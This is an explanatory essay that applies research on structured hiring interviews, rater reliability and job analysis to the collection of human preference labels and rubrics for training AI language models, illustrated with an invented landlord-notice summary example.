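# Lessons from personnel selection research for collecting human preference labels

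## Hiring interviews, preference labels and how ratings are judged

Personnel selection is how employers assess job applicants and decide whom to hire. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, and much of their work concerns interviewers and supervisors who watch the same person but give different scores. Preference labelling is much newer but has a similar problem. Companies that build AI language models pay people to read a model's responses and record which one is better, or how good each one is. They use these records, called preference labels, to train and compare models. Interviewers and labellers both have to turn an impression of quality into a choice or a number, and neither can look up the right answer.

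Research on human judgement has so far had little influence on how developers collect labels. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure, and point out that decades of findings on anchoring, context effects and mental shortcuts have rarely been applied to the evaluation of open-ended text. Hiring research is an unusually practical branch of that work. Much of it produces interview guides, rating forms and training courses that a labelling team could copy or adapt.

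### Selection and appraisal

*Industrial-Organizational Psychology* (2018), a textbook chapter from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, uses the term "predictor" for anything an employer scores before hiring, such as a test, work simulation or interview. In a typical study, researchers record applicants' scores on a predictor, measure how well the new employees do the job after some time at work (the "criterion"), and calculate how closely the two sets of numbers are related. Most interviews are loose conversations in which each applicant may get different questions. A structured interview has fixed, job-related questions and a fixed scoring method, and it predicts job success considerably better.

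Performance appraisal is the rating of people already in the job. A supervisor who fills in an appraisal form has usually watched the employee for months, will keep working with them, and may be deciding their pay, whereas an interviewer meets a stranger once and has to predict how they will perform. The two fields share many researchers and methods, but much of the evidence on rating scales and rater training comes from appraisal, where large organisations have supervisors fill in the same form every year. SIOP gives the example of a dependability scale from 1 (unacceptable) through 3 (average) to 5 (superior). It also describes comparing employees two at a time, and notes that some raters are generous and others harsh whatever the employee does.

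Preference labelling has something in common with both hiring interviews and performance appraisal. The labeller judges existing work, as a supervisor does, but knows nothing else about its author and moves on to the next item within minutes or hours. Findings about appraisal therefore need to be applied to labelling with some care, particularly where they depend on a supervisor's memory or on office politics. Hiring research has a further complication, because the criterion in a selection study is often a supervisor's rating, so the researchers are checking one set of fallible judgements against another.

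### How one label reaches a model

In an invented example, a tenant pastes a landlord's notice into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The notice ends the tenancy and requires the tenant to move out by 30 April. Response A has two short sentences and gives the correct date. Response B fills most of a screen with headings, a checklist and kind words about moving house, but gives the deadline as 31 May.

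A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The developer produces the pair by running the model twice, which gives different texts because generation is partly random, or by running two versions of the model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and also included human-written summaries in some of the pairs.

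Labellers can often record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback, describes a five-point scale from strong preference for A to strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie. Before training, developers commonly reduce the answer to one chosen and one rejected response. The record is then the same whether a labeller slightly preferred A for its brevity or strongly preferred it because B had the wrong date.

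From many such records the developer trains a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for each response. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If *a* and *b* are the scores of the two responses, then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A label favouring B therefore produces a larger correction, which lowers A's score and raises B's. If three quarters of labellers chose B, the best-fitting scores would put B ahead by about 1.1 (the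 logarithm of 3), regardless of the date the landlord had written.

Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would yield the same 73% chance of the first response being preferred as any other pair one point apart. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a response is good, since the rater may have chosen the better of two wrong responses.

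In the last stage, the model being trained writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human looks at the individual responses during this stage. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its starting point, partly because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data.

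Training a model on human preference labels can achieve a lot with relatively little labour. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. If that group favoured headings and checklists, the model could learn to use them in its answers to everyone.

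### Where the two settings correspond

"Rater" can stand for the interviewer, the supervisor and the labeller alike. The rest of the correspondence is mostly straightforward.

| Hiring | Preference labelling | Tenancy example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Response | Response A or response B |
| Interviewer | Labeller | The person comparing the two summaries |
| Interview question | Prompt | The request to summarise the notice |
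| Job performance | *(open)* | *(open)* |

Labelling already has the advantage in one row of the table. The two responses being compared always answer the same prompt, whereas employers need a rule to make interviewers ask every applicant the same question. The bottom row is harder to fill in. It could hold an expert's verdict or the tenant's satisfaction a month later, among other measures, and these may disagree.

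### Who labels in 2026

Developers may not need raters when a program can check the answer, as it can for much mathematics and code. For other tasks, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are preferences and rubrics (written lists of the qualities or requirements to score). People or AI judges (language models that stand in for human raters) can give preferences or score answers against a rubric.

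In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Lambert also says that models now write most of the example answers used in early training, while preference labels come from a mixture of people and models. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact mixture in their latest models. AI judges do much of the routine scoring in evaluation, but developers still need human labels to check the judges.

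How to divide the work between human and AI raters seems to depend on how checkable the question is. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, an AI rater gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as human experts 96.2% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The rubrics consisted of objective checks, such as computed values and required fields. An example would be "Gives 30 April as the moving-out date". Agreement was lower in *GDPval* (2025), which covers realistic tasks from many occupations and asked experts which of two whole pieces of work was better. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

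Human labelling has therefore moved towards scarce expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that doctors, lawyers and engineers are teaching and grading models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that one supplier, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, though that covers training data of every kind. Ordinary comparisons are still in use too. Lambert's *Lecture 8* puts the annualised revenue of Arena, which is built on people's votes between pairs of responses, at about $100 million in 2026.

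Some judgements are poorly suited to AI raters. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that AI ratings may replace human ones where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, work on "fuzzy" subjects in which experts can still supervise well, but only for a small number of outputs. In this setup a few human judgements guide a lot of automated scoring, so a careless one does more harm than it did when people labelled everything.

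### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. If ten labellers all prefer response B because it looks thorough, their ratings are perfectly reliable. But if the developer wanted accurate summaries, the ratings measure the wrong thing, and collecting ten more from similar people would only make the error look better established.

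Stiennon and colleagues recount that in an earlier project, the quality researchers wanted didn't match what labellers evaluated, and the trained model wrote summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, they gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and tracked agreement throughout. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% (±2 points) of a set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4 points). Labellers had evidently learned the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers shared it. This agreement doesn't show that the standard was right, however, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether some labels record a preference at all.

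### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure of reliability: the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses and each picks the left-hand response half the time at random, both will pick left on about 25 pairs and both will pick right on about 25, so they will agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 75, they have covered 25 of the 50 points between chance and perfect agreement, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. With the same 50% chance agreement, the 77% and 73% above become kappas of roughly 0.54 and 0.46.

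Chance agreement rises when one answer is more common, so a percentage agreement reported without the mix of answers can greatly overstate the raters' reliability. Two raters who each choose the longer response nine times in ten, without reading either, will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1) and have a kappa of zero. In *MKA*, about 70% of verdicts were passes, so chance agreement was 57.6%, and the AI rater's 96.2% agreement gave a kappa of 0.911.

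Agreement also depends on the items. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and voted unanimously on the other. Two annotators drawn at random from the split group would agree slightly less than half the time, but it would be odd to blame their training, because the two summaries may have been about equally good. Comparing the agreement rates of two labelling teams makes sense only if they worked on pairs of similar difficulty.

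Expertise and practice do not always produce high agreement between raters. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their kappas were between 0.45 and 0.64. An AI rater agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the researchers then used AI raters alone. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but agreement with moderately reliable experts is weak evidence that either the experts or the AI measured the skills correctly.

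For scores on a numerical scale, researchers usually report the correlation between raters. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when raters put the same items near the top and the same items near the bottom. It is not affected by one rater being more severe than another. If one supervisor gives three employees 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though they disagree on every score. For a two-way choice in which both raters use each option half the time, correlation and kappa are equal, so 75% agreement is also a correlation of 0.5.

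### What unreliability does to validity

Noise in a rating weakens its correlation with everything else. The attenuation formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the criterion)

The true correlation is the one that error-free measures would show. Suppose a single interviewer's scores have a reliability of .44. Suppose also, very generously, that the quality the interviewer is trying to judge completely determines job performance, and that the employer measures performance without error. The observed correlation would still be only 1 × √(.44 × 1), or about .66. Choosing better questions can't raise it above .66 unless the reliability of the interviewer's scores also rises.

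Realistic cases fall well below it. With a true correlation of .60, an interview reliability of .44 and a criterion reliability of .50, the observed correlation is .60 × √(.44 × .50), or about .28. Researchers often correct such a result for measurement error. Dividing .28 by √.50 removes the error in the criterion and leaves about .40 as an estimate of how well the interview scores predict actual performance. Removing the interviewer's error too would bring back .60, but employers have to rely on scores that contain that error.

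The formula also applies to labels. A reliability of .50, which is 75% agreement on a balanced two-way choice, sets a ceiling of √.50, or about .71. Two raters who each pick the better response about 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on about 75% of pairs. Agreement alone can't distinguish them from two raters who each pick the worse response 85% of the time, because they would agree just as often.

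The ceiling is also correct only if raters make their mistakes independently, and labellers can easily share the same mistakes. If most labellers skim, and formatting impresses most people who skim, they will agree on response B. The measured reliability will then rise, and the calculated ceiling with it, but the labels will be no better. Employers can discover shared mistakes, slowly, when the people they hired do the job badly. A labelling team can calculate the .71 from its own data, but it can't make the same check because it has no record of what happened to the tenant.

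## How much structure improves hiring interviews

Researchers have compared interview scores with later job performance hundreds of times, and most reviews favour structured interviews over unstructured ones. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) lists twelve meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that favour structure. Researchers agree much less about the size of the advantage, and they know even less about which parts of a structured interview produce it.

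### The 15 components

Campion, Palmer and Campion (1997) defined structure as anything that standardises an interview or otherwise helps the interviewer decide what to ask and how to judge the answers, so an interview can have a little structure or a lot. They listed 15 components, seven about the interview's content and eight about evaluation. Levashina and colleagues later asked 30 specialists to rate how well each component fitted each group. The ratings supported the original grouping for every component except control of ancillary information (what interviewers see besides the interview itself, such as test scores or references), which the specialists leaned towards moving into the evaluation group.

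Levashina and colleagues looked for each component in 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010. The right-hand column below gives the share of interviews in which they found it.

| Group | Component | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Base the questions on an analysis of the job | 71% |
| Content | Ask every applicant the same questions | 74% |
| Content | Limit prompts and follow-up questions | 27% |
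| Content | Use better types of question, such as asking what the applicant did in a past situation | 78% |
| Content | Hold a longer interview or ask more questions | 19% |
| Content | Control ancillary information | 17% |
| Content | Take no questions from the applicant until afterwards | 6% |
| Evaluation | Rate each answer, or use several scales | 71% |
| Evaluation | Use anchored rating scales | 66% |
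| Evaluation | Take detailed notes | 19% |
| Evaluation | Use more than one interviewer | 45% |
| Evaluation | Keep the same interviewers for all applicants | 13% |
| Evaluation | Don't discuss applicants between interviews | 4% |
| Evaluation | Train the interviewers | 52% |
| Evaluation | Combine the scores with a formula | 11% |

A labelling team could adopt most of the evaluation group unchanged. The content group needs more adapting because labellers don't ask the questions. It applies instead to whoever chooses the prompts and what else appears on the labeller's screen.

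### Two sets of estimates

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gave structured interviews a validity of .51 and unstructured interviews .38, and these were the standard figures for many years. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered them to .42 and .19. It also lowered the estimates for most other selection methods, and structured interviews ranked first, ahead of job knowledge tests at .40 and cognitive ability tests at .31.

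Correlations of this size are hard to picture. Suppose an employer hires two applicants at random and later finds out which of them does the job better. If interview scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the better performer also had the higher interview score is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the validity. A worthless interview gives 50%. A validity of .19 gives 56%, .42 gives 64% and .51 gives 67%. Even a good structured interview would put more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

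Schmidt and Hunter took their interview figures from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which gathered 245 correlations from studies of 86,311 people. The observed correlations averaged .28 for structured interviews and .21 for unstructured ones, and the unstructured average came from only nine results. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings, by the method described in the previous section, raised the averages to .37 and .27. A second correction, for range restriction, raised them to Schmidt and Hunter's .51 and .38.

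### Range restriction

If an employer interviews 100 people and hires the 50 with the highest scores, a researcher can compare interview scores with job performance only for those 50. Their scores vary less than those of all 100, so other influences account for more of the differences in their performance. The correlation between scores and performance is therefore lower than it would have been if the employer had hired everyone.

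The usual correction needs a ratio, *U*, which is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If the employer hires the top half on interview scores alone, the spread falls to 60% of its original size and *U* is 1.67. The corrected correlation is then

*U* × *r* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

McDaniel and colleagues could find *U* for only 14 of their 245 results. Those 14 values averaged 1.47, and they applied that average to all 245 results. Putting *r* = .37 and *U* = 1.47 into the formula gives .51, and *r* = .27 with the same *U* gives .38.

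Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but think researchers have used it on the wrong studies. In a predictive study, researchers score applicants and later see how those hired perform. In a concurrent study, they interview people who already work for the company. Only predictive studies can supply *U*, because a concurrent study has no rejected applicants to measure. But the employer in a concurrent study hired its staff by an earlier method, so the spread of the new interview's scores has shrunk only to the extent that they correlate with that method. If the two methods correlate at .50 and the employer originally hired 30% of applicants, the spread falls only to about 90% of its value among applicants, and *U* is about 1.11.

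In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 80% of the studies across meta-analyses of selection methods were concurrent. Researchers had taken a large range correction from the minority of predictive studies and applied it to the concurrent ones too. McDaniel and colleagues hadn't reported which of their studies were concurrent and which were predictive, so Sackett and colleagues dropped the range correction for that data and kept .37 and .27.

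Sackett and colleagues then added a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues, most of whose studies were new. Its observed correlations were .36 for structured interviews and .13 for unstructured ones. Huffcutt and colleagues had raised these to .70 and .36, partly by assuming that employers in the concurrent studies had originally hired only 5% of their candidates. Sackett and colleagues thought that assumption was not credible, so they corrected only the predictive studies for range restriction and got .45 and .18. They then averaged the old and new data, weighted by sample size, and got .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones.

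The advantage of structured over unstructured interviews grew from .13 to .23 between the two sets of estimates because the newer studies found a much larger difference between them. Dropping the correction for range restriction doesn't explain the growth, since doing so in the older data reduced the advantage from .13 to .10.

### The case against an advantage

Frank Schmidt, who co-wrote the 1998 review, later came to doubt that structured interviews were more valid than unstructured ones. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalysed McDaniel and colleagues' data with two newer methods.

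The first was a different range correction, for the common case in which an employer selects people on something other than the interview score alone. Selection of that kind narrows the real differences between people but leaves the random error in their interview scores untouched. Oh and colleagues assumed that the spread of scores had shrunk to 68% (1/1.47) for both kinds of interview. Unstructured scores contain more error, so the real differences behind them must have shrunk further to bring the total down to 68%. The formula is

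remaining spread of real differences = √((.68² − (1 − reliability)) / reliability)

The answer is .49 for unstructured interviews, which have a reliability of .71, and .60 for structured interviews, which have a reliability of .84. The unstructured interviews therefore received the larger correction, and the two validities were almost equal, at .556 and .562.

The second method adjusted for studies that researchers may have left unpublished. If nobody has held back results, the small studies in a meta-analysis should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Among the studies of structured interviews, too few small ones had low results. A procedure called trim and fill estimated that 19 studies were missing, in addition to the 106 in the data, and added estimated results for them, which lowered the structured figure to .450. It found none missing for unstructured interviews.

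| Analysis | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | .51 | .38 |
| Sackett and colleagues | .42 | .19 |
| Oh and colleagues, no corrections | .27 | .19 |
| The same, with missing studies filled in | .20 | .19 |
| Oh and colleagues, new range correction | .56 | .56 |
| The same, with missing studies filled in | .45 | .56 |

The range correction is the weaker half of this case because it depends heavily on the 68% figure, which comes from the same 14 results that Sackett and colleagues objected to. If the true figure were nearer 90%, both corrections would be small and unstructured interviews would gain little from the difference between them. The missing studies are a bigger challenge to the claim that structure helps, because filling them in almost removes the advantage before any other correction. Oh and colleagues present this result as a sensitivity test, not a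 new estimate, since nobody can check whether the 19 studies exist. Their data also doesn't include the newer studies, where it would take a lot of suppressed results to explain the observed difference (.36 versus .13).

Oh and colleagues suggest that unstructured interviews may do well because they pick up general mental ability. They also cite a study by Schmidt and Zimmerman in which the average of three or four unstructured interviews was about as valid as one structured interview. If so, much of the benefit of structure is reliability, which an employer could also get by adding interviewers.

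Other researchers have published replies to Sackett and colleagues. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, argue that there is no compelling evidence that concurrent studies suffer less restriction than predictive ones. They cite older meta-analyses in which the two designs gave roughly equal validities. They also object that a lack of good information about restriction doesn't show that there was none, and they would rather estimate the applicants' spread from national test norms, adjusted downwards, than make no correction. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that the new figures depend on too many subjective decisions. Kulikowski mainly defends ability tests, arguing that employers select for reasoning and learning whether or not they use a test, so existing staff already have a narrow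 range of ability.

That argument could also apply to interviews. Hardly anyone gets a job without one, so most people in a concurrent study have probably already passed an interview. Sackett and colleagues answer that range restriction becomes serious only when the old and new methods correlate above about .70 and the employer hired one applicant in ten or fewer. They consider the average study unlikely to meet both conditions. This seems right for the typical case, since a casual chat with a manager some years ago is unlikely to correlate that highly with a new structured interview. The figure of .42 may still be somewhat low. The evidence on balance favours structure, though by an amount that depends on which studies and corrections one accepts.

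### Copying a structured interview

The validity of structured interviews varies widely across studies, with a standard deviation of .19 after removing variation due to chance and some other statistical causes. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of validities run from .18 to .66. Given two hired applicants, the interview would identify the better performer 56% of the time at the bottom of that range and 73% at the top. One structured interview in ten has a validity below .18, which is no better than the average unstructured interview. Unstructured interviews vary almost as much, and about a tenth of them have no validity.

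So an employer who adopts "a structured interview" can't count on a validity of .42. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer a method with a lower average validity but less risk of a very low one. Their example is biodata, a questionnaire about an applicant's background, scored by which answers have been associated with good job performance. Its average validity is .38, and its 10th percentile is .26.

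Some of the variation probably reflects how carefully employers design their interviews, and some reflects differences in jobs and in how researchers measured performance. The term "structured interview" also covers very different procedures. Kulikowski imagines Maria, the manager of a local company, who reads that structured interviews are valid and wonders what to do about it. There is no standard structured interview she can buy, and even random questions asked in a fixed order would be structured to some degree. A labelling team that writes a rubric in an afternoon is in much the same position, because the rubric adds structure but the results depend on the quality of its contents.

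Results may also vary with what interviewers are trying to measure. Job performance includes both core tasks and contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, and an interview may predict one better than the other. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a meta-analysis that examines validity separately for each construct, meaning each quality an interviewer sets out to measure. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us* (2024), the sample contained more than 30,000 people, interviews explained 9% of the variance in job performance, and accuracy was low for both kinds of interview and for both task-specific and broader skills.

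The 9% of variance explained, which the trade article treats as a failure, is equivalent to a correlation of .30, because variance explained is the square of the correlation. That is between Sackett and colleagues' estimates of .19 and .42, and is enough to identify the better of two employees about 60% of the time. The breakdown by construct should concern people who write rubrics more, because raters' overall scores can be reasonably valid even if the separate scores for accuracy, tone or completeness are not all good measures of those qualities.

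### Which components do the work

If a company replaces its informal interviews with fixed questions, anchored scales and trained pairs of interviewers, and its predictions improve, it can't tell which change or combination of changes was responsible. Most research on structured interviews has the same limitation, because it tests several components together. The interviews that Levashina and colleagues examined used an average of about six of the 15 components of structure. They list as open questions whether six is enough and what each further component would add.

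The bundles also tend to contain the same components. About three quarters of the interviews used the same questions for everyone, and two thirds used anchored scales. Only four of the 104 kept interviewers from discussing applicants between interviews, and about eleven combined scores with a formula. Formulas were used in 19% of real hiring interviews and 3% of mock interviews set up for research. These counts may be too low because Levashina and colleagues could record only what each article described. For example, one article reported that its interview had 11 of the 15 components but identified only seven.

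Some of the rarely used components are among the easiest for a labelling team to adopt. Labellers who work alone at a screen can't discuss a response unless the team arranges it, and software can apply a formula to their scores at no extra cost. But a validity of .42 is poor evidence for either practice, because very few of the interviews it is based on are likely to have used either one. Evidence for each practice has to come from research that tested it separately.

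### Interviewers who feel well informed

Many employers still prefer unstructured interviews, perhaps partly because these interviews seem to work. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) describes a case from 1979, when the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students, whom the school had already rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and a further year of training, their grades, clinical work, honours and dropout rates did not differ meaningfully from those of the students the school had first accepted. Range restriction is less of a concern here than usual because the school admitted people who had interviewed badly.

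In their first experiment, Dana and colleagues had 76 students each interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's previous grade average and heard that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most then predicted a second student's grades using only background information and previous grades.

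Some of the interviewees answered at random for the second half of the interview. They looked at the first letters of the last two words in each question, and said yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet and no if they didn't. Asked "Do you usually study at night?", an interviewee would answer no, because A is in the first half and N is in the second. Other interviewees answered truthfully throughout. Some of them were asked only yes-or-no and either-or questions, while the rest were asked whatever the interviewer chose.

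Predictions made after an interview correlated .31 with the students' actual grades, compared with .61 for predictions made without one and .65 for previous grades alone. The interviewers had the best predictor, previous grades, but used it less well after meeting the student. Dana and colleagues explain this by dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the influence of relevant information.

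The random answers made no detectable difference. Predictions were, if anything, slightly more accurate after a partly random interview than after a truthful one, and interviewers were just as likely to agree that they had learned something valuable. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, and 32 of them saw one with random answers throughout. When told afterwards that the answers might have been random, 19 of those 32 still judged the interview genuine. In a third experiment, participants believed so strongly in interviews that they preferred a random one to none.

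The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that people can't tell when an interview is useless. The first experiment had only seven semester averages to predict, from five interviewees. In the second, predictions were about equally accurate with an interview (.28) and without (.26), although across the two experiments combined they were still more accurate without one. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* cites a 2021 paper by Highhouse and colleagues that failed to replicate the basic dilution effect. By contrast, students had a false sense of being informed both when they conducted the interviews and when they only watched.

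A labelling team could easily make the same mistake. For example, if it shows labellers a model's reasoning alongside each response, they may well report that the reasoning helps them judge. To find out whether it does, the team would have to show the reasoning to some labellers and only the response to others, then compare how many known errors each group catches.

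## Deciding what raters should judge

A labelling team can't count the errors its raters catch until it has decided what an error is. Employers similarly have to decide what a job requires before they can judge applicants for it. Basing the questions on an analysis of the job is the first of the 15 components of interview structure. Most of the others depend on it, because scales and training can make interviewers consistent only about what the questions cover. Levashina and colleagues found that 82% of mock interviews were based on a job analysis, compared with 65% of real hiring interviews. The difference may be due to chance, but a fair number of employers seem to skip this step.

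### Job analysis, step by step

One common method starts from critical incidents, which are short accounts of something an employee did that made a clear difference, for better or worse. John Flanagan, who led psychological research for the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, described the method in 1954. Suppose an advice line for tenants wants to hire an adviser.

1. Collect incidents. Supervisors and experienced advisers describe calls that went notably well or badly, including what the adviser did and what happened next. One recalls an adviser who asked for the date on a letter, saw that the time to appeal ran out the next day, and got the caller an appointment that afternoon. Another recalls an adviser who was so busy comforting a caller that the deadline never came up.
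2. Group the incidents into dimensions. Staff sort them into piles that seem to involve the same quality, and name each pile. Both of these incidents would go under "spotting what is urgent". If a second group of staff sorts the incidents very differently, the piles need clearer definitions.
3. Weight the dimensions. Staff judge how often each quality matters and how much harm follows when an adviser lacks it. They might give 40 points out of 100 to spotting what is urgent, 30 to knowing the law, 20 to plain explanation and 10 to keeping records.
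4. Write questions for each dimension. "A caller reads you a letter from her landlord and asks what it means. What do you want to know first?" comes almost straight from the first incident, which also tells interviewers what a good answer would contain.

Incidents are useful because they are specific. Staff will mention deadlines when asked about calls that went wrong, but when asked what makes a good adviser, they will probably mention patience and communication, which would suit almost any job.

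A labelling team can follow the same steps with responses in place of calls. It would collect responses that helped people or got them into trouble, sort these responses into dimensions, weight the dimensions, and turn each one into something a rater can check. The team needs people who know what happened after the response, such as housing advisers whose clients have acted on a chatbot's summary. Labellers who see only the text can report what impressed them but not what caused harm.

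Developers more often start from the prompt. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each prompt without seeing any responses. Two annotators worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. Hiding the responses stops annotators from tailoring the items to a favourite, but also from learning about mistakes that nobody expected. A team would therefore do well to study incidents from old responses before writing items for new prompts.

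Guidelines can also start from disagreement between raters. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) had research assistants label the same sample independently, discuss the items they disagreed on, and label the reshuffled sample again until they reached a target level of agreement. They repeated this with new samples, and wrote up their guidelines only after reaching the target on a new sample at the first attempt. On six tasks, a language model's agreement with human labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher on the kappa scale when it followed the refined guidelines than when it followed guidelines written in a single draft. But the human labels came from people using the refined guidelines, so the comparison favoured those guidelines. The discussions clearly produced a standard that a model could follow, but this comparison can't establish whether it was a better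 standard.

### Deficiency and contamination

A measure is deficient if it leaves out something important, and contaminated if something irrelevant affects it. For measures of job performance, psychologists call these faults "criterion deficiency" and "criterion contamination". If the advice line judged its advisers by calls answered per hour, the measure would be deficient because it would leave out whether the advice was correct, and contaminated because it would depend partly on which shift an adviser worked.

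Interviews can have the same faults. Many interviewers begin with small talk to put the applicant at ease, but Levashina and colleagues point out that this lets them form an impression from matters unrelated to the job before the first real question. They expect that limiting small talk would improve validity by reducing contamination, but only about 5% of the interviews they examined limited it.

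Suppose that most raters prefer response B, the long summary of the landlord's notice with the wrong date. Their labels are deficient if nobody checked the date, and contaminated if the headings swayed them. Telling raters to check the date addresses the deficiency, but the headings can still affect how they judge everything else. Neither problem necessarily lowers agreement between raters, because they can make the same mistake.

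Some researchers have tried to automate the search for both faults. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), five simulated experts each propose aims for a task, and the method merges these into a weighted list. The simulated experts then rate how well each rubric item serves each aim, from 0 to 3, which exposes items that serve no aim or only a minor one. The method also mixes in impostors, such as generic statements about quality and plausible items from a neighbouring subject, to check whether the ratings separate them from the real items. This is a reasonable way to find contamination, but it is less likely to find deficiency because the list omits any aim that none of the simulated experts proposed.

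### Three meanings of "helpful"

Labelling instructions often tell raters to choose the more helpful response. For a tenant who has just received a frightening notice, a helpful response might explain what the notice says, offer support, or set out what to do and by when. Response A is more informative, while Response B is more supportive and has a checklist that makes it look more actionable. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive can choose B and still be following the instructions.

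Raters' explanations suggest that they often have correctness in mind. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) counted keywords in the reasons raters wrote for their choices. In every set of labels it examined, words such as "accurate", "complete" and "missing" were more common (42% to 68% of reasons) than words such as "helpful" and "useful" (about 11% to 39%). Keywords are a crude guide, because a rater can write "accurate" after choosing a response that only looks thorough.

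A response can also look helpful without helping. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) measured how accurately and quickly people answered maths and trivia questions using plans written by a model. Preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped. So even "actionable" needs a definition, since it could mean that a response contains steps or that people who follow the steps succeed.

Early instructions ranked competing aims. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. The contractors were told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful labeller could therefore prefer one response in the first task and the other in the second. For Sparrow, a dialogue model from the same year, DeepMind separated the aims. Raters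 chose the better reply in one task, and in another they judged whether the model had broken a particular rule, such as a rule against making threats. The developers then combined the two kinds of judgement, so raters did not have to weigh helpfulness against rule-breaking.

More recent systems can change the ranking depending on the request. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on four dimensions, three for safety and one for helpfulness. Each dimension is weighted from 0 to 3, depending on whether the request is harmful, sensitive or harmless. An agent that breaks a non-negotiable criterion gets a penalty score for the whole dimension. This scheme resembles the third step of a job analysis, which weights each quality according to the harm its absence would do. But Loye and colleagues chose the weights by testing which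 ones trained the model best, whereas an employer would consult people who know the work.

### Rubric scoring in HealthBench

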